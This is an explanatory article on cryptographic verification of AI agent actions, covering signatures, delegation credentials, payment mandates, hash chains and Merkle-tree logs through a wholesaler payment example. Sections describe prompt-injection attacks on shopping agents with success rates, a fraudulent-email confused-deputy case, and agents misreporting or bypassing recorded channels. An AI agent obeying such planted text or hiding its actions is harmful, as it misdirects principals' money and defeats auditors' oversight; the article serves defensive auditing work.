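# Cryptographic verification of AI agent actions and its limits

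## Checking an agent's actions from outside

Cryptographic verification of AI agent actions uses digital signatures, tamper-evident records and mathematical proofs to let an outsider check what an AI agent did without trusting whoever runs it. An *agent* is an AI model together with the software that lets it take actions through tools. An *action* is one call by the agent to something outside itself, such as a payment order to a bank, a change to a file or a message to a customer. Cryptographers developed most of the techniques before agents existed, for electronic signatures, audit logs and checking work that a customer had outsourced to someone else's computer. Agents have given them a new use. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (2026), a draft circulated at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, points out that agents now carry out payments, trades and contracts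 at machine speed, often with nobody reviewing each step as it happens.

*Trust by design* (Wee, 2026) describes a change in what people want to verify. When the worry was deepfakes, they wanted to know whether an image or recording was authentic. With agents, they want to know what a system did and under whose authority, which authenticating a file does not establish. Outsiders have little public information to start from. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which covers 30 widely used agents, found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries.

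### A payment and the parties to it

For example, a wholesaler has a rule that its agent may pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros, and only to approved suppliers 12, 17 and 31. The agent pays 4,800 euros to supplier 17.

The wholesaler is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The *operator* is the software company that runs the agent and holds its logs and keys. A *verifier* is an outside party who checks evidence about the payment without having to trust the operator. The verifier could be the wholesaler's auditor or insurer, or the supplier if it says the money never came.

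Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) note in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that one firm can hold several of these roles. If the wholesaler ran the agent on its own servers, it would be both principal and operator, and its auditor would need evidence that did not depend on trusting the wholesaler.

### Why the operator's log is weak evidence

The usual record of such a payment is a line in a log, which the software around the model writes and the operator stores. If a dispute arises months later, the operator produces that line. Suppose the agent had really paid 5,800 euros, or had paid supplier 71. The software company, as the operator, might then owe the wholesaler the money, so it would have more reason than anyone else to change the line, and it also has the easiest access to the file. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) calls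 a record that the operator can silently edit "evidence of intent, not evidence of fact".

The log can be wrong even when the operator is honest. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) points to agents that misbehave because of a bug or prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a text that the agent reads, such as an invoice. The misbehaving code also writes the log, so the operator passes on a false log in good faith.

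An operator can seal its log with a cryptographic fingerprint or its own signature. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hearsay* that such a seal shows only that the record has not changed since it was written, so a false entry can carry a valid seal. They call a record *hearsay* if only its writer's word supports it, after the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct does not prove that conduct. They count a record as evidence when someone who was not there can check it without trusting the writer.

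The operator's log is still useful. Engineers use it to find faults, and an entry that counts against the operator is more credible than one in its favour. If the software company's log contains a payment of 5,800 euros, the wholesaler can use that entry against the company, but the company cannot clear itself with the same log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) formalizes this asymmetry in a model where the audited party may leave out an action but never records one it did not take. In this model, a single authenticated violation can contradict a claim about a whole month of payments, but supporting the claim requires independent records that would have shown any violation.

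### Constraining and auditing

*Constraining* an agent means stopping a forbidden action before it takes effect, while *auditing* means establishing afterwards what the agent did. A common way to constrain an agent is to put a gate between it and its tools. The gate is a program that lets an action through only if a written rule allows it. If the agent tries to make a 5,200-euro payment that no rule allows, the gate blocks the order before it reaches the bank. An auditor works after the money has gone, and has to show that the payment was made, who received it, and which rule it broke.

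Sources differ slightly on whether auditing happens only after a run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after the run. Kühlewind and Birkholz call their form of auditing "inherently post-hoc" and leave live enforcement out of their design, though they allow that the same records might support it.

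A gate protects the wholesaler's money but by itself gives an outsider no evidence, because the outsider has only the operator's word that it was switched on. The agent's settings are not enough either. Zhao notes that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only a record of the run shows what it did. Auditing supplies that record but does not return the money, so it is most useful where somebody can still recover the payment, claim damages or change the rule for next time.

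The gate and the recorder both depend on *complete mediation*, the condition that every action passes through the checking or recording point. If the agent can also make a payment by logging in to the bank with an old password from a forgotten file, the gate does not stop the payment and the recorder does not record it.

### The basic tools

A *hash function* turns data of almost any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), always produces a 256-bit digest. Any change to the data, such as altering 4,800 to 4,900 in the payment record, will almost certainly change the digest. NIST calls the standard's functions secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that fits a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest. An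 operator who could find such a pair might prepare two payment records with the same digest, show the auditor the harmless one and later produce the other in court.

A *commitment* is a short fingerprint of a piece of data that makes any later change detectable. The operator hashes the payment record and gives the auditor the digest. Months later, the operator hands over the record and the auditor hashes it. A match shows that this is the record the operator had at the start. However, a bare hash can reveal the record. The wholesaler's rule allows three suppliers and, counted in cents, 500,000 amounts, so anyone who knows the record's other details can hash all 1.5 million candidates on a laptop in a few seconds and see which one matches. To prevent this, the operator hashes a long random number $r$ together with the record $m$, so that the commitment is $c = H(r, m)$, and keeps $r$ secret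 until disclosure. The commitment then hides the record from others and still binds the operator to it.

A digital signature uses a *private key* $sk$, which its holder keeps secret, and a *public key* $pk$, which anyone may know. The holder signs a message $m$ by computing the *digital signature* $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m)$, and anyone can check it by running $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma)$, which returns "accept" or "reject". If somebody raises the amount in a signed order for 4,800 euros, the check returns "reject". According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) says that a recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, and that the security of the whole system depends on the secrecy of the private key.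 Verification shows only that the signature was made with the matching private key, so the verifier must learn some other way whose key it is and who else has a copy. A *receipt* is a signed record of one action that states at least who acted, what they called, with what input and when.

Some claims are about a computation, for instance that a particular model, given the invoice, produces an order for 4,800 euros. Cryptographers call the party making such a claim the *prover* and the party checking it the *verifier*. Nobody needs to trust the prover, and checking the claim should ideally take far less work than repeating the computation. Here the operator would be the prover and the auditor the verifier. The computer scientist Justin Thaler explains that, unlike with a textbook proof, the prover and verifier may exchange messages, and an invalid proof has a tiny but nonzero chance of passing.

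A check has *soundness* if a false claim passes it only with negligible probability, under stated assumptions. If a prover with a false claim passes one random question half the time, it passes 40 independent questions with probability $2^{-40}$, less than one in a trillion. The assumptions often concern computing power. Thaler distinguishes interactive proofs from *arguments*, in which convincing "proofs" of false statements may exist but finding one would take an impractical amount of computation. Practical hashes and signatures rely on similar assumptions. Soundness also covers only the statement being proved. For example, a sound proof that the order and invoice amounts match does not show that the invoice is genuine.

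Cryptographers and chip makers combine these parts into larger ones, including Merkle trees, attestations, and zero-knowledge proofs. A Merkle tree commits to a long list of records with a single hash. An attestation is a statement, signed by hardware or its vendor, about which program a machine loaded. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about its private inputs.

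### Who might deceive

Every guarantee of this kind holds against some parties and fails against others. With the 4,800 euros there are four to consider.

The agent may misreport its own actions. It can state in its summary that it paid supplier 17 when it paid someone else, or leave out a second payment. One defence is to keep records that the agent cannot write to. The operator, however, can edit, delete or invent entries, or run a cheaper model than the one it sells. Signing entries with the operator's own key gives little protection, because the operator can change an entry and sign it again. If a separate firm keeps the log, it may drop an entry, or show one version to the wholesaler and another to the auditor, but it cannot forge an entry that needs a signing key it does not hold. An outsider with a stolen key can sign a payment order that the agent never issued, and the signature will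 pass every mathematical check.

Published designs differ in which parties they treat as untrusted. Dai and colleagues assume an honest operator, but consider a harness, the software that drives the agent and writes its record, that may omit, invent or alter entries. Figuera lets the adversary control both the agent and the operator's machines, but assumes that it holds none of the signing keys of the services the agent calls, and that at least one of those services is honest. For the wholesaler, the bank would be such a service. Kühlewind and Birkholz distrust the agent and only partly trust the store of records. They concede that their architecture does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of collusion across all roles. Sahu warns that anyone who obtains the signer's key can produce a well-formed log of events that never happened. A buyer offered a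 "tamper-evident" log therefore needs to know who could detect tampering and whose tampering they could detect.

### The claims an outsider may want checked

The word "verified" has the same defect. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses it always name the validator, the source of the evidence, how the validator is separated from the actor, and where checking stopped. Zhao asks for four things before anyone opens a record: the rule and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records and who wrote them, and the method for reaching a verdict. The claim "our agent is safe" doesn't meet these requirements. An auditor can work with a claim such as "every payment the agent made in March met the payment rule then in force, judged by comparing the agent's receipts with the bank's statement".

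Even a claim about one payment contains several separate claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next. For each claim in the table below, the right-hand column gives a case where that claim is true but the one in the next row is false.

| Claim | For the 4,800 euros | How it can hold while the next claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Someone used the agent's key to sign the payment order | The wholesaler never gave the holder of that key permission to pay anyone |
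| Who authorised | The wholesaler permitted this agent to make this payment | The permission is genuine, but the operator later changed the amount in the log |
| Record intact | Nobody has altered the entry since the agent's software wrote it | The entry is untouched, but a second payment left no entry |
| Record complete | Every payment the agent made has an entry | No payment is missing, but one entry describes a transfer that the bank never made |
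| Event real | The bank moved 4,800 euros to supplier 17 | The money moved, but the operator had swapped the declared program for another |
| Program as declared | The declared program, in the declared version, sent the order | The program asked a model on another machine, which returned a false result |
| Computation correct | The stated model, given this invoice, produces this order | The model's genuine output is an order for 5,200 euros |
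| Rule obeyed | The amount is at most 5,000 euros and the payee is supplier 12, 17 or 31 | The payment is within the rule, but the invoice is a forgery and the wholesaler owed nothing |
| No harm done | The wholesaler owed the money and nobody is worse off for the payment | |

The rows need not be satisfied in order. The bank may well have moved the money even though the operator's log is incomplete, and a payment can obey the rule even if nothing was signed. Some verifiers also need only some of the rows. A supplier that denies receiving the money is disputing whether the payment happened, while an insurer deciding whether its policy covers a loss may care mainly about who authorised the payment and whether it broke the rule.

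## Who acted, and on whose authority

Before the bank carries out the order for 4,800 euros, it has to check that a certain key signed it (*authentication*) and that the holder of that key had permission to give the order (*authorisation*).

An order can pass the signature check but fail the authorisation check, or the reverse. Suppose the wholesaler withdraws the agent's permission on Friday, but the agent still has its key and sends the order on Monday. The signature verifies, but the payment is unauthorised. Or suppose the wholesaler has approved the payment to supplier 17, but a software fault sends the order without a signature. The bank then cannot tell whether the order came from the agent or a stranger.

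Permission to act in general is also different from permission for one particular action. Yossif (2026), in *Problem Statement*, points out that a person grants authority at one moment and the agent uses it later, perhaps thousands of times, when the person is absent. A valid login then shows that the agent holds some authority, but not that a particular payment's payee and amount fall within the limits the person signed.

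### What a key identifies

An agent's public key can stay the same while nearly everything about the agent and its operator changes. Within a month, the operator might replace the model with a cheaper one, give the agent a web browser, rewrite its standing instructions and then sell the business, and the bank would still see the same key.

Whether an agent still counts as the same one after a change depends on what the verifier relies on. If a wholesaler approved the agent after trying it on 200 old invoices, that trial is almost no evidence of how it will perform with a new model. An insurer who wants to know whom to sue cares whether the business running the agent has been sold, and hardly at all about the model. Anyone who designs an identity scheme has to choose which changes cancel the old permission. If every change does, the agent loses its permission with each software update, but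 if none does, the identity only links a name to a key.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, draws the line between what an agent is able to do and what it happens to be working on. The agent's certificate names its model and contains a hash of its complete tool list:

$$H = \mathrm{SHA256}\big(\{(\text{name}_i, \text{version}_i, h_i, P_i)\}\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is a hash of tool $i$'s code and $P_i$ is its set of permissions. Each time the agent requests access, a checkpoint hashes the current tool list and compares the result with the certificate. If somebody has added a browser, the hashes differ and the checkpoint denies access until a person or organisation issues a new certificate. The hash excludes conversations, memories and user instructions, because otherwise the agent would need a new certificate for every invoice it read.

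The scheme adds very little time to a tool call. On an Apple M2 computer, Zhou measured about 0.62 milliseconds in total, including 97 microseconds to check the chain of certificates and the time to write a log entry. The call itself usually takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. A company that wants to keep its tool list secret can prove facts about the certificate without showing it, but the check then takes 13.8 milliseconds.

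However, the comparison depends on software to report the current tool list accurately. Zhou assumes that an attacker may take over agents but not the organisations that run them. A software company that wanted to hide a new tool from the wholesaler could send the old list to the checkpoint.

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) requires an agent to prove its identity instead of reporting it. The agent's identifier combines a commitment to its program, a hash of its configuration and the identity of the user responsible for it. To authenticate itself, the agent produces a series of zero-knowledge proofs. The first shows that the face in front of the camera matches the registered owner, and the second shows that the local configuration matches the hash on a blockchain. Each later proof shows that the committed program carried out one turn of the agent's work. A thief who has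 the agent's key but runs a different program cannot produce these proofs.

On an Apple M1 computer, the face proof took 15 seconds, the configuration proof 31 seconds and each turn 38 to 40 seconds. A job of three turns therefore takes about 2 minutes and 43 seconds to prove, and verifying each proof takes 14 to 93 milliseconds. That delay is acceptable for an invoice due in thirty days, but not for a customer at a checkout. Registering an agent used about 508,000 gas, the unit Ethereum uses to charge for computation. The face check suits a personal assistant better than an agent that pays invoices overnight in a data centre.

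The proofs cover the program around the model, not the model, which runs on a remote server. (Zhou describes Binding Agent ID as proving the model's entire computation in about 120 seconds, which matches neither the design nor the timings that Lin and colleagues published.) The two schemes therefore notice different changes:

| What changes under the same key | Zhou's certificate | Binding Agent ID (Lin and colleagues) |
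|---|---|---|
| Model | Notices if the agent declares a different model; a secret swap only comes to light if someone reruns the model | Proves which server answered, but not which model ran there |
| Tools | Refuses access after any change, unless a closed-source tool keeps its public description and changes its code | Notices a change in the program or configuration, but can miss a tool that the agent picks up while running |
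| Instructions | Ignores what users tell the agent | Notices a change to the policies in the registered configuration, but not a misleading message |
| Operator | Accepts a new owner who takes over the key and certificate | Requires the registered owner's face |

### Passing authority on

Agents often split their work. The wholesaler's agent might read and match invoices and leave the bank orders to a *sub-agent*, a second agent that works for the first. The bank then receives an order signed with a key it has never seen and needs to trace the order back to the wholesaler.

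The wholesaler signs a *credential* for the agent. The credential contains the agent's public key, sets the limits (at most 5,000 euros, to supplier 12, 17 or 31) and expires at the end of the year. To pay the invoice from supplier 17, the agent signs a second credential for the sub-agent. This one contains the sub-agent's public key, allows one payment of up to 4,800 euros to supplier 17 and expires in an hour. The sub-agent signs the payment order with its own private key and sends the bank the order and both credentials.

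In general, credential $C_i$ contains a public key $pk_i$, a set of permitted actions $A_i$ and an expiry date, and the previous holder signs it with $sk_{i-1}$. The bank already knows the wholesaler's key $pk_0$. It accepts an action $a$ from the last holder, number $k$, if every signature verifies, if nobody has revoked any of the credentials and none has expired, and if

$$A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \dots \supseteq A_k \quad\text{and}\quad a \in A_k .$$

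The first condition in the formula lets authority shrink at each step but never grow. If the sub-agent's credential allowed 6,000 euros, the bank would reject it, even if the agent's signature on it were valid. The sub-agent's signature on the order stops someone who has only copied the credentials from using them.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes an order for these checks. The verifier starts with the last credential and works back to the first, checking the signature, the narrowing of permissions and the revocation status at each step. It never relies on earlier validity results. Each delegation also needs a rule that allows the delegating agent's type to delegate to the receiving agent's type, up to a maximum depth.

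The narrowing rule applies to one chain at a time, so it doesn't limit what several chains can spend together. Suppose the wholesaler allows its agent 5,000 euros in total, and the agent allows two sub-agents 5,000 euros each. Both chains pass because neither sub-agent's limit exceeds the agent's, but together the sub-agents can spend 10,000 euros. To catch this, the bank or some other party has to keep a running total across all chains that start from the same credential.

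Most online services handle delegation with *OAuth*, in which an authorisation server gives an app a limited *access token* so that the app doesn't need the user's password. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an alternative for agents, still prefers OAuth for people logging in to services within one organisation, because it is mature and well understood. OAuth usually expresses a token's limits as *scopes*, such as permission to make payments. Yossif objects that a scope covers a whole class of operations, so the same scope allows a payment of 48 euros to supplier 17 and a payment of 48,000 euros to a stranger.

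An agent can delegate in OAuth through *token exchange*, in which it sends its token to the authorisation server and receives a new one. The new token can state that one party acts on behalf of another. But Reece (2026) notes in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that an outside verifier cannot use the token to check that authority narrowed at every step, or that the original principal stayed the same. The verifier has to trust the server's policy.

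Some tokens make narrowing a matter of mathematics. In a *macaroon*, the issuer computes a tag from a secret key $K$ with HMAC, a hash function that also takes a key:

$$t_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, \text{token name}), \qquad t_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(t_0, \text{“only supplier 17”})$$

The agent passes on $t_1$ with the written restriction and keeps $t_0$ to itself. The sub-agent can add another restriction in the same way, but it cannot remove one because it cannot compute $t_0$ from $t_1$. A verifier who knows $K$ checks the token by recomputing the tags. *AIP* points out that anyone who can verify a macaroon with $K$ can also forge one. That may be acceptable inside one company, but not when the verifier is another company's bank. *Biscuit* tokens avoid this problem by using public-key signatures, and they include a small logic language for the restrictions. *Vouchsafe* (2026) notes that verifiers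 can check these tokens offline.

### Payment mandates

A *mandate* is a set of limits that a person signs in advance and a verifier can compare with a later action. The most detailed public design is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), meant mainly for shopping. Google published the first version in 2025 and version 0.2 in April 2026.

In the simpler of its two modes, the user is present and sees and approves the final basket. In the other, the agent buys while the user is away. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps of this second mode. If the wholesaler used it to order goods from supplier 17, the purchase would go as follows.

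1. The agent drafts *open* mandates that state the wholesaler's limits and contain the agent's public key. A *trusted surface*, a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model, displays them, and an employee approves them.
2. The agent agrees a basket with supplier 17, and the supplier signs the contents and the price.
3. The agent fills in *closed* mandates for this purchase and signs them with its own key. They contain the hash of the supplier's signed basket, and each also contains a hash of the open mandate on which it depends.
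4. The supplier checks the mandate for the goods. The wallet provider checks the one for the payment before it releases any means of paying. Both test the purchase against the wholesaler's limits and return signed receipts.

The hashes prevent anyone from attaching a payment mandate for one basket to a more expensive one, or moving the agent's signature from a strict open mandate to a looser one. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on payees, amounts, total budget, payment methods and repeated use. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the parties to run their checks in deterministic code, even where a language model handles the conversation.

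The protocol only partly prevents an agent from spending the same permission twice. After presenting one open mandate, the agent must wait for a rejection before it presents another, but a misled agent may break that rule. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* allows wallets, networks and payment processors to reject overlapping mandates but does not require them to. Version 0.2 also leaves out delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it would not cover the wholesaler's sub-agent. Yossif notes that because the protocol's limits concern payments, they do not carry over to other actions, such as exporting data or changing a configuration.

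The card industry is working on several schemes. Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, and Mastercard has contributed *Verifiable Intent*, a framework it developed with Google for recording what a user authorised. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is turning the two into specifications. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has published a draft framework for comment. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the parties to a card payment see the consumer's instructions to the agent, which they do not routinely exchange today.

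Other groups overlap with these. In September, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International launched a "Know-Your-Agent" framework to help card networks and digital wallets recognise trusted agents, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework*. A month earlier, the stablecoin company Rain and about two dozen other firms formed a group to standardise authorisation (Adams, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*, 2026). There is little evidence yet of how well any of this works in practice. When Aviv and colleagues analysed AP2 in August 2026, they found no complete public deployment and had to build their own.

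### Withdrawing authority, and crossing company lines

Suppose that at 10:00 the wholesaler revokes the agent's permission to pay supplier 31. If the bank checks every order with the wholesaler's server, it learns of the change at once, but each payment has to wait for the server, and none goes through when the server is down. The bank could instead keep its own copy of the revocation list and refresh it every hour, but then an order to pay supplier 31 at 10:40 might still pass.

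Reece calls the conflict between offline checking and prompt revocation "a central tension" and asks for a compromise. The list of revoked permissions must be signed, so that nobody can restore a permission by editing the list, and the verifier must refuse to act on a list older than a fixed limit. That limit is a business decision, since an hour may be fine for office supplies but far too long for large transfers. Short expiry periods also help, and AP2 recommends the shortest one in which the agent can finish its task.

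Delegation gets harder when the parties belong to different organisations. The wholesaler's agent might hire a currency agent from another company, and that agent might send an order to a foreign bank that has never dealt with the wholesaler and has no contract with it. The bank needs to know whose authority lies behind the order, whether every step in the chain narrowed that authority, and whether the currency company substituted a different principal. According to Reece, no widely deployed mechanism lets the bank check all this locally while also supporting revocation and a combined audit trail across the companies.

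Part of this is an engineering problem. The wholesaler can publish its key where any bank can find it, without an agreement between the two. But the bank still has to find out whether a key published under the wholesaler's name belongs to that company, and a signature can't prove that at first contact. Someone has to check a company register, rely on an authority that has already done so, or take the risk. After that, the wholesaler can sign each new key with the old one, so the bank doesn't have to do this again.

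The standards work is at an early stage. Reece's document is an individual draft addressed to an IETF working group. It lists requirements but proposes no mechanism, and it expires in March 2027. Yossif's document is also a problem statement by one person, and no working group had adopted it when it appeared in July 2026.

More concrete proposals compete with each other. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes an IETF draft, HDP, that uses a chain of signatures to record which human originally delegated a task. *AIP* puts identity, permissions and history into one growing token, in some cases using Biscuit's logic language. *InterSAGE* instead calculates the remaining permissions as the overlap of sets, which is simpler to check than a logic language. It argues that HDP and the OAuth extensions do not carry the narrowing of permissions through a whole supply chain of agents, but it is itself a competing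 proposal.

The other line of work extends OpenID Connect, the login layer that many websites use on top of OAuth. Lin and colleagues describe a 2025 research proposal for tokens that contain an agent's identifier, its capabilities and details of the delegation. They object that the proposal depends on central identity providers and works poorly across organisations, a difficulty the IETF drafts also describe.

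### A misleading email

Suppose every credential is in order. The wholesaler's mandate contains the usual limits on amount and payee. It identifies the suppliers by number, and the agent looks up their bank accounts. A criminal posing as supplier 17 sends an email saying that the company has changed banks and asking for the open invoice to be paid to its new account. The agent updates the account and pays the criminal 4,800 euros.

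If the bank or an auditor then repeats the checks, they all pass. The wholesaler signed the mandate. The right agent signed the order, with its declared model and tools. The amount is below the limit, the order names supplier 17, and nobody had revoked anything. The signed statements are all true, but none of them is about who owns the new account.

This is a case of the *confused deputy* problem, in which one party manipulates a program into misusing authority that another party gave it. The criminal did this without the agent's key or the wholesaler's permission. Reece describes a version in which an agent with general permission for a type of action applies it to something that belongs to somebody else. The remedy for that version is to check both the agent's permission and the principal's own right to the thing. This check doesn't help the wholesaler, which has the right to spend its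 own money. Reece leaves prompt injection out of scope because limits on authority do not stop an agent from misusing the authority it has.

Experiments with AP2 show how easily this happens. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early attack study, found that the mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that leads to it. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) then tested three attacks in which a dishonest merchant hides text in a product description. The tests used the Gemini Flash-Lite models that are the default in AP2's sample agents. The first attack made the agent fetch another user's payment details and succeeded 90% of the time. The second produced a validly signed basket that differed from what the user had seen, and it succeeded 56% of the time.

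The third attack contained no instructions, so a model's training to ignore commands in web pages would not apply. The merchant added one factual claim about stock or about how one product developed from another, and the agent switched from the cheaper item to the more expensive one 73.3% of the time. The attack worked to some degree on all seventeen Google models in the study. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time on one model from another company, so training can probably help, but a buyer can't reliably tell in advance which model will resist.

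### Whether narrower mandates and fresh approval are enough

AP2's security document assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It argues that the limits in the mandate keep the worst-case damage "strictly bounded" even if the model chooses badly. A company can also require a person's approval for risky payments. The argument is sound within limits, which the wholesaler's case shows.

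If the mandate had listed account numbers instead of supplier numbers, the bank would have rejected the payment to the criminal's account. A monthly budget would limit the damage from attacks that still get through. With a limit of 5,000 euros per payment and no monthly budget, ten successful emails in a month could cost the wholesaler 50,000 euros. A budget of 20,000 euros would cap the loss at that amount.

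A limit works only if someone writes it into the mandate. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present creates mandates with no limits at all, and that the accompanying software reports no violation when the list of limits is empty. The sample agent for purchases with the user absent does set permitted payees and an amount range. No mandate can stop the agent from fetching someone else's payment details, because it looks those up before there is a basket and so before any mandate applies.

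Other attacks stay inside the limits. Suppose the next email says that supplier 17 has sold its invoice to supplier 31, which should now receive the 4,800 euros. Supplier 31 is on the list and its account is correct, so the payment passes, although the wholesaler owes it nothing. The wholesaler could prevent this by issuing a separate mandate for each invoice, with the payee and amount filled in, but somebody would then have to read every invoice, which is the work the wholesaler bought the agent to do.

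A defence developed by Louck and colleagues has the same limit. It ties each lookup of payment details to the session that requested it, and each item in the basket to the listing the agent saw. In their tests, this blocked the first two attacks without stopping any legitimate purchase. The third attack leaves a basket that matches the listing, so the defence can only show the user the extra spending and ask for approval. It doesn't need to ask about purchases within a budget the user has stated.

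Reece counts an approval only if it covers the exact action, including its amount, target and principal, and works only once. The requirement for approval must also survive delegation, so that a sub-agent cannot drop it. Two developers have described implementations that meet much of this standard, but neither system yet passes the approval requirement along with the delegated authority. Reece adds that evidence of what an approval screen was supposed to display does not prove what the approver saw or understood.

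An employee asked to approve "4,800 euros to supplier 17, new account" may have been misled by the same email as the agent. Approval helps if she has information the attacker cannot influence, for instance from calling the supplier on a number in an old contract. It helps less when she has two hundred requests to review in one morning. Yossif suggests keeping approval for cases near the edge of the mandate, but admits that a badly chosen threshold either leaves the fixed limits as the only real protection or makes employees approve everything by hand again. For the wholesaler, a change of bank account would be a better trigger than a high amount, since the email asked for an ordinary payment.

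All of these limits depend on complete mediation, which means that every action has to pass through the check. An agent that also holds the wholesaler's own bank password can pay without showing any mandate. Reece therefore separates the claim that a delegation is valid from the claim that it governed the action. A verifier who cannot rule out that the agent acted by another route should report whether the delegation governed the action as indeterminate, even when every signature in the chain is valid.

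## Whether the record is intact and complete

Signatures and mandates let an auditor check one payment at a time. To find out everything the agent did in March, the auditor needs the agent's log. A log has *integrity* if nobody has changed, removed or reordered an entry after the recorder wrote it. It has *consistency* if its keeper shows everyone the same log, and *completeness* if every action the agent took has an entry.

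A log can have integrity and consistency without being complete. Suppose the agent makes 212 payments in March and the recorder writes an entry for each. If the agent makes one more payment with an old bank password that bypasses the recorder, the log is still the same, byte for byte. No hash, signature or proof computed from the log can therefore reveal the extra payment, so the auditor needs evidence from outside the log.

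### Hash chains

In a *hash chain*, each receipt contains the hash of the one before it. Receipt number $i$ has the form

$$e_i = (a_i,\; H(e_{i-1}),\; \sigma_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the description of the action and $\sigma_i$ is a signature on the other two parts. The first receipt has no earlier hash to include.

Say receipt 41 is for the 4,800 euros to supplier 17. If somebody changes the amount to 4,900, the hash of receipt 41 no longer matches the one stored in receipt 42. Correcting the stored hash invalidates receipt 42's signature and changes receipt 42's own hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in receipt 43. Deleting receipt 41 or swapping it with another breaks the chain in the same way.

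The chain gives much less protection against the holder of the signing key, who is often the operator. The key holder can change receipt 41 and then rebuild and re-sign every later one, and the new chain will pass every check unless someone outside has kept one of the original hashes. Shortening the log is even easier because it needs no key. Deleting the last ten of 212 receipts leaves a valid chain of 202.

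Sahu points out that the auditor can detect a shortened log only with information kept outside it. At minimum, the auditor needs a signed statement identifying the chain and giving its number of receipts and the hash of the last one. If the auditor receives such a statement every evening, they can detect whether the operator later produces a log with fewer receipts, or the same number with different contents.

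### Merkle trees

To confirm that receipt 41 belongs to a chain whose last hash she holds, the auditor has to hash every receipt from 41 to the end. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. The recorder hashes each receipt, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash remains, the *root*. The usual construction is

$$h_i = H(\mathtt{0x00} \,\|\, e_i), \qquad \text{parent} = H(\mathtt{0x01} \,\|\, \text{left} \,\|\, \text{right})$$

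where $\|$ means joining two strings. The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a receipt.

In a log of eight receipts, $h_{12}$ denotes the parent of $h_1$ and $h_2$, $h_{1234}$ the parent of $h_{12}$ and $h_{34}$, and so on. The auditor has the root and wants to know whether receipt 3 is in the log. The operator sends her an *inclusion proof*, which consists of $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$.

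1. She hashes receipt 3 to get $h_3$ and combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$.
2. She combines $h_{12}$ with $h_{34}$ to get $h_{1234}$.
3. She combines $h_{1234}$ with $h_{5678}$ and compares the result with the root.

If they match, receipt 3 is in the log in exactly this form, because to fake a match, a forger would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

Each time the log doubles in length, the proof grows by one hash. The proof for a log of $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) receipts has 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. If each receipt takes 512 bytes, the log itself is about 537 megabytes.

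A *consistency proof* shows that an old version of the log is the beginning of the current one. Suppose the auditor kept the root when the log had six receipts, and it now has eight. The operator sends $h_{1234}$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$, and she computes both roots:

$$\text{old} = H(\mathtt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{56}), \qquad \text{new} = H(\mathtt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{1234} \,\|\, H(\mathtt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{56} \,\|\, h_{78}))$$

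If both are right, the first six receipts are unchanged and the operator has only added to the end. The size of these proofs also grows with the logarithm of the log's length.

### Two versions of one log

A dishonest operator can maintain two versions of a log, a deception cryptographers call *equivocation* or a split view. Suppose the operator shows the wholesaler a log that includes receipt 41 and shows the insurer one that omits it. Both logs have valid signatures, and the operator can produce valid proofs for either, so neither recipient can detect the deception alone. But if they compare the roots they received for logs of the same length, the roots will differ, and no consistency proof can connect the two versions.

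The main precedent for dealing with equivocation is *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. If a certificate authority makes a mistake or is hacked, it can issue a certificate for a bank's website to a criminal without the bank finding out. The logs are Merkle trees that the bank can search for certificates in its name. Zhang (2026) notes in *Right to History* that the system now protects billions of certificates and relies on *gossip*, in which outsiders compare the roots they have seen, to catch a log that equivocates.

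A *witness* is an outside party that routinely makes this comparison. It stores the last root it signed for a log. When the keeper presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the proof passes, without having to read the receipts. If there are five witnesses and the auditor requires signatures from three, two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one witness must have signed both. With $n$ witnesses and a threshold of $q$ signatures, at least $2q - n$ witnesses would have to cheat by signing both roots. Raising the threshold from three to four increases that number from one to three, but then two offline witnesses are enough to prevent new roots from being accepted.

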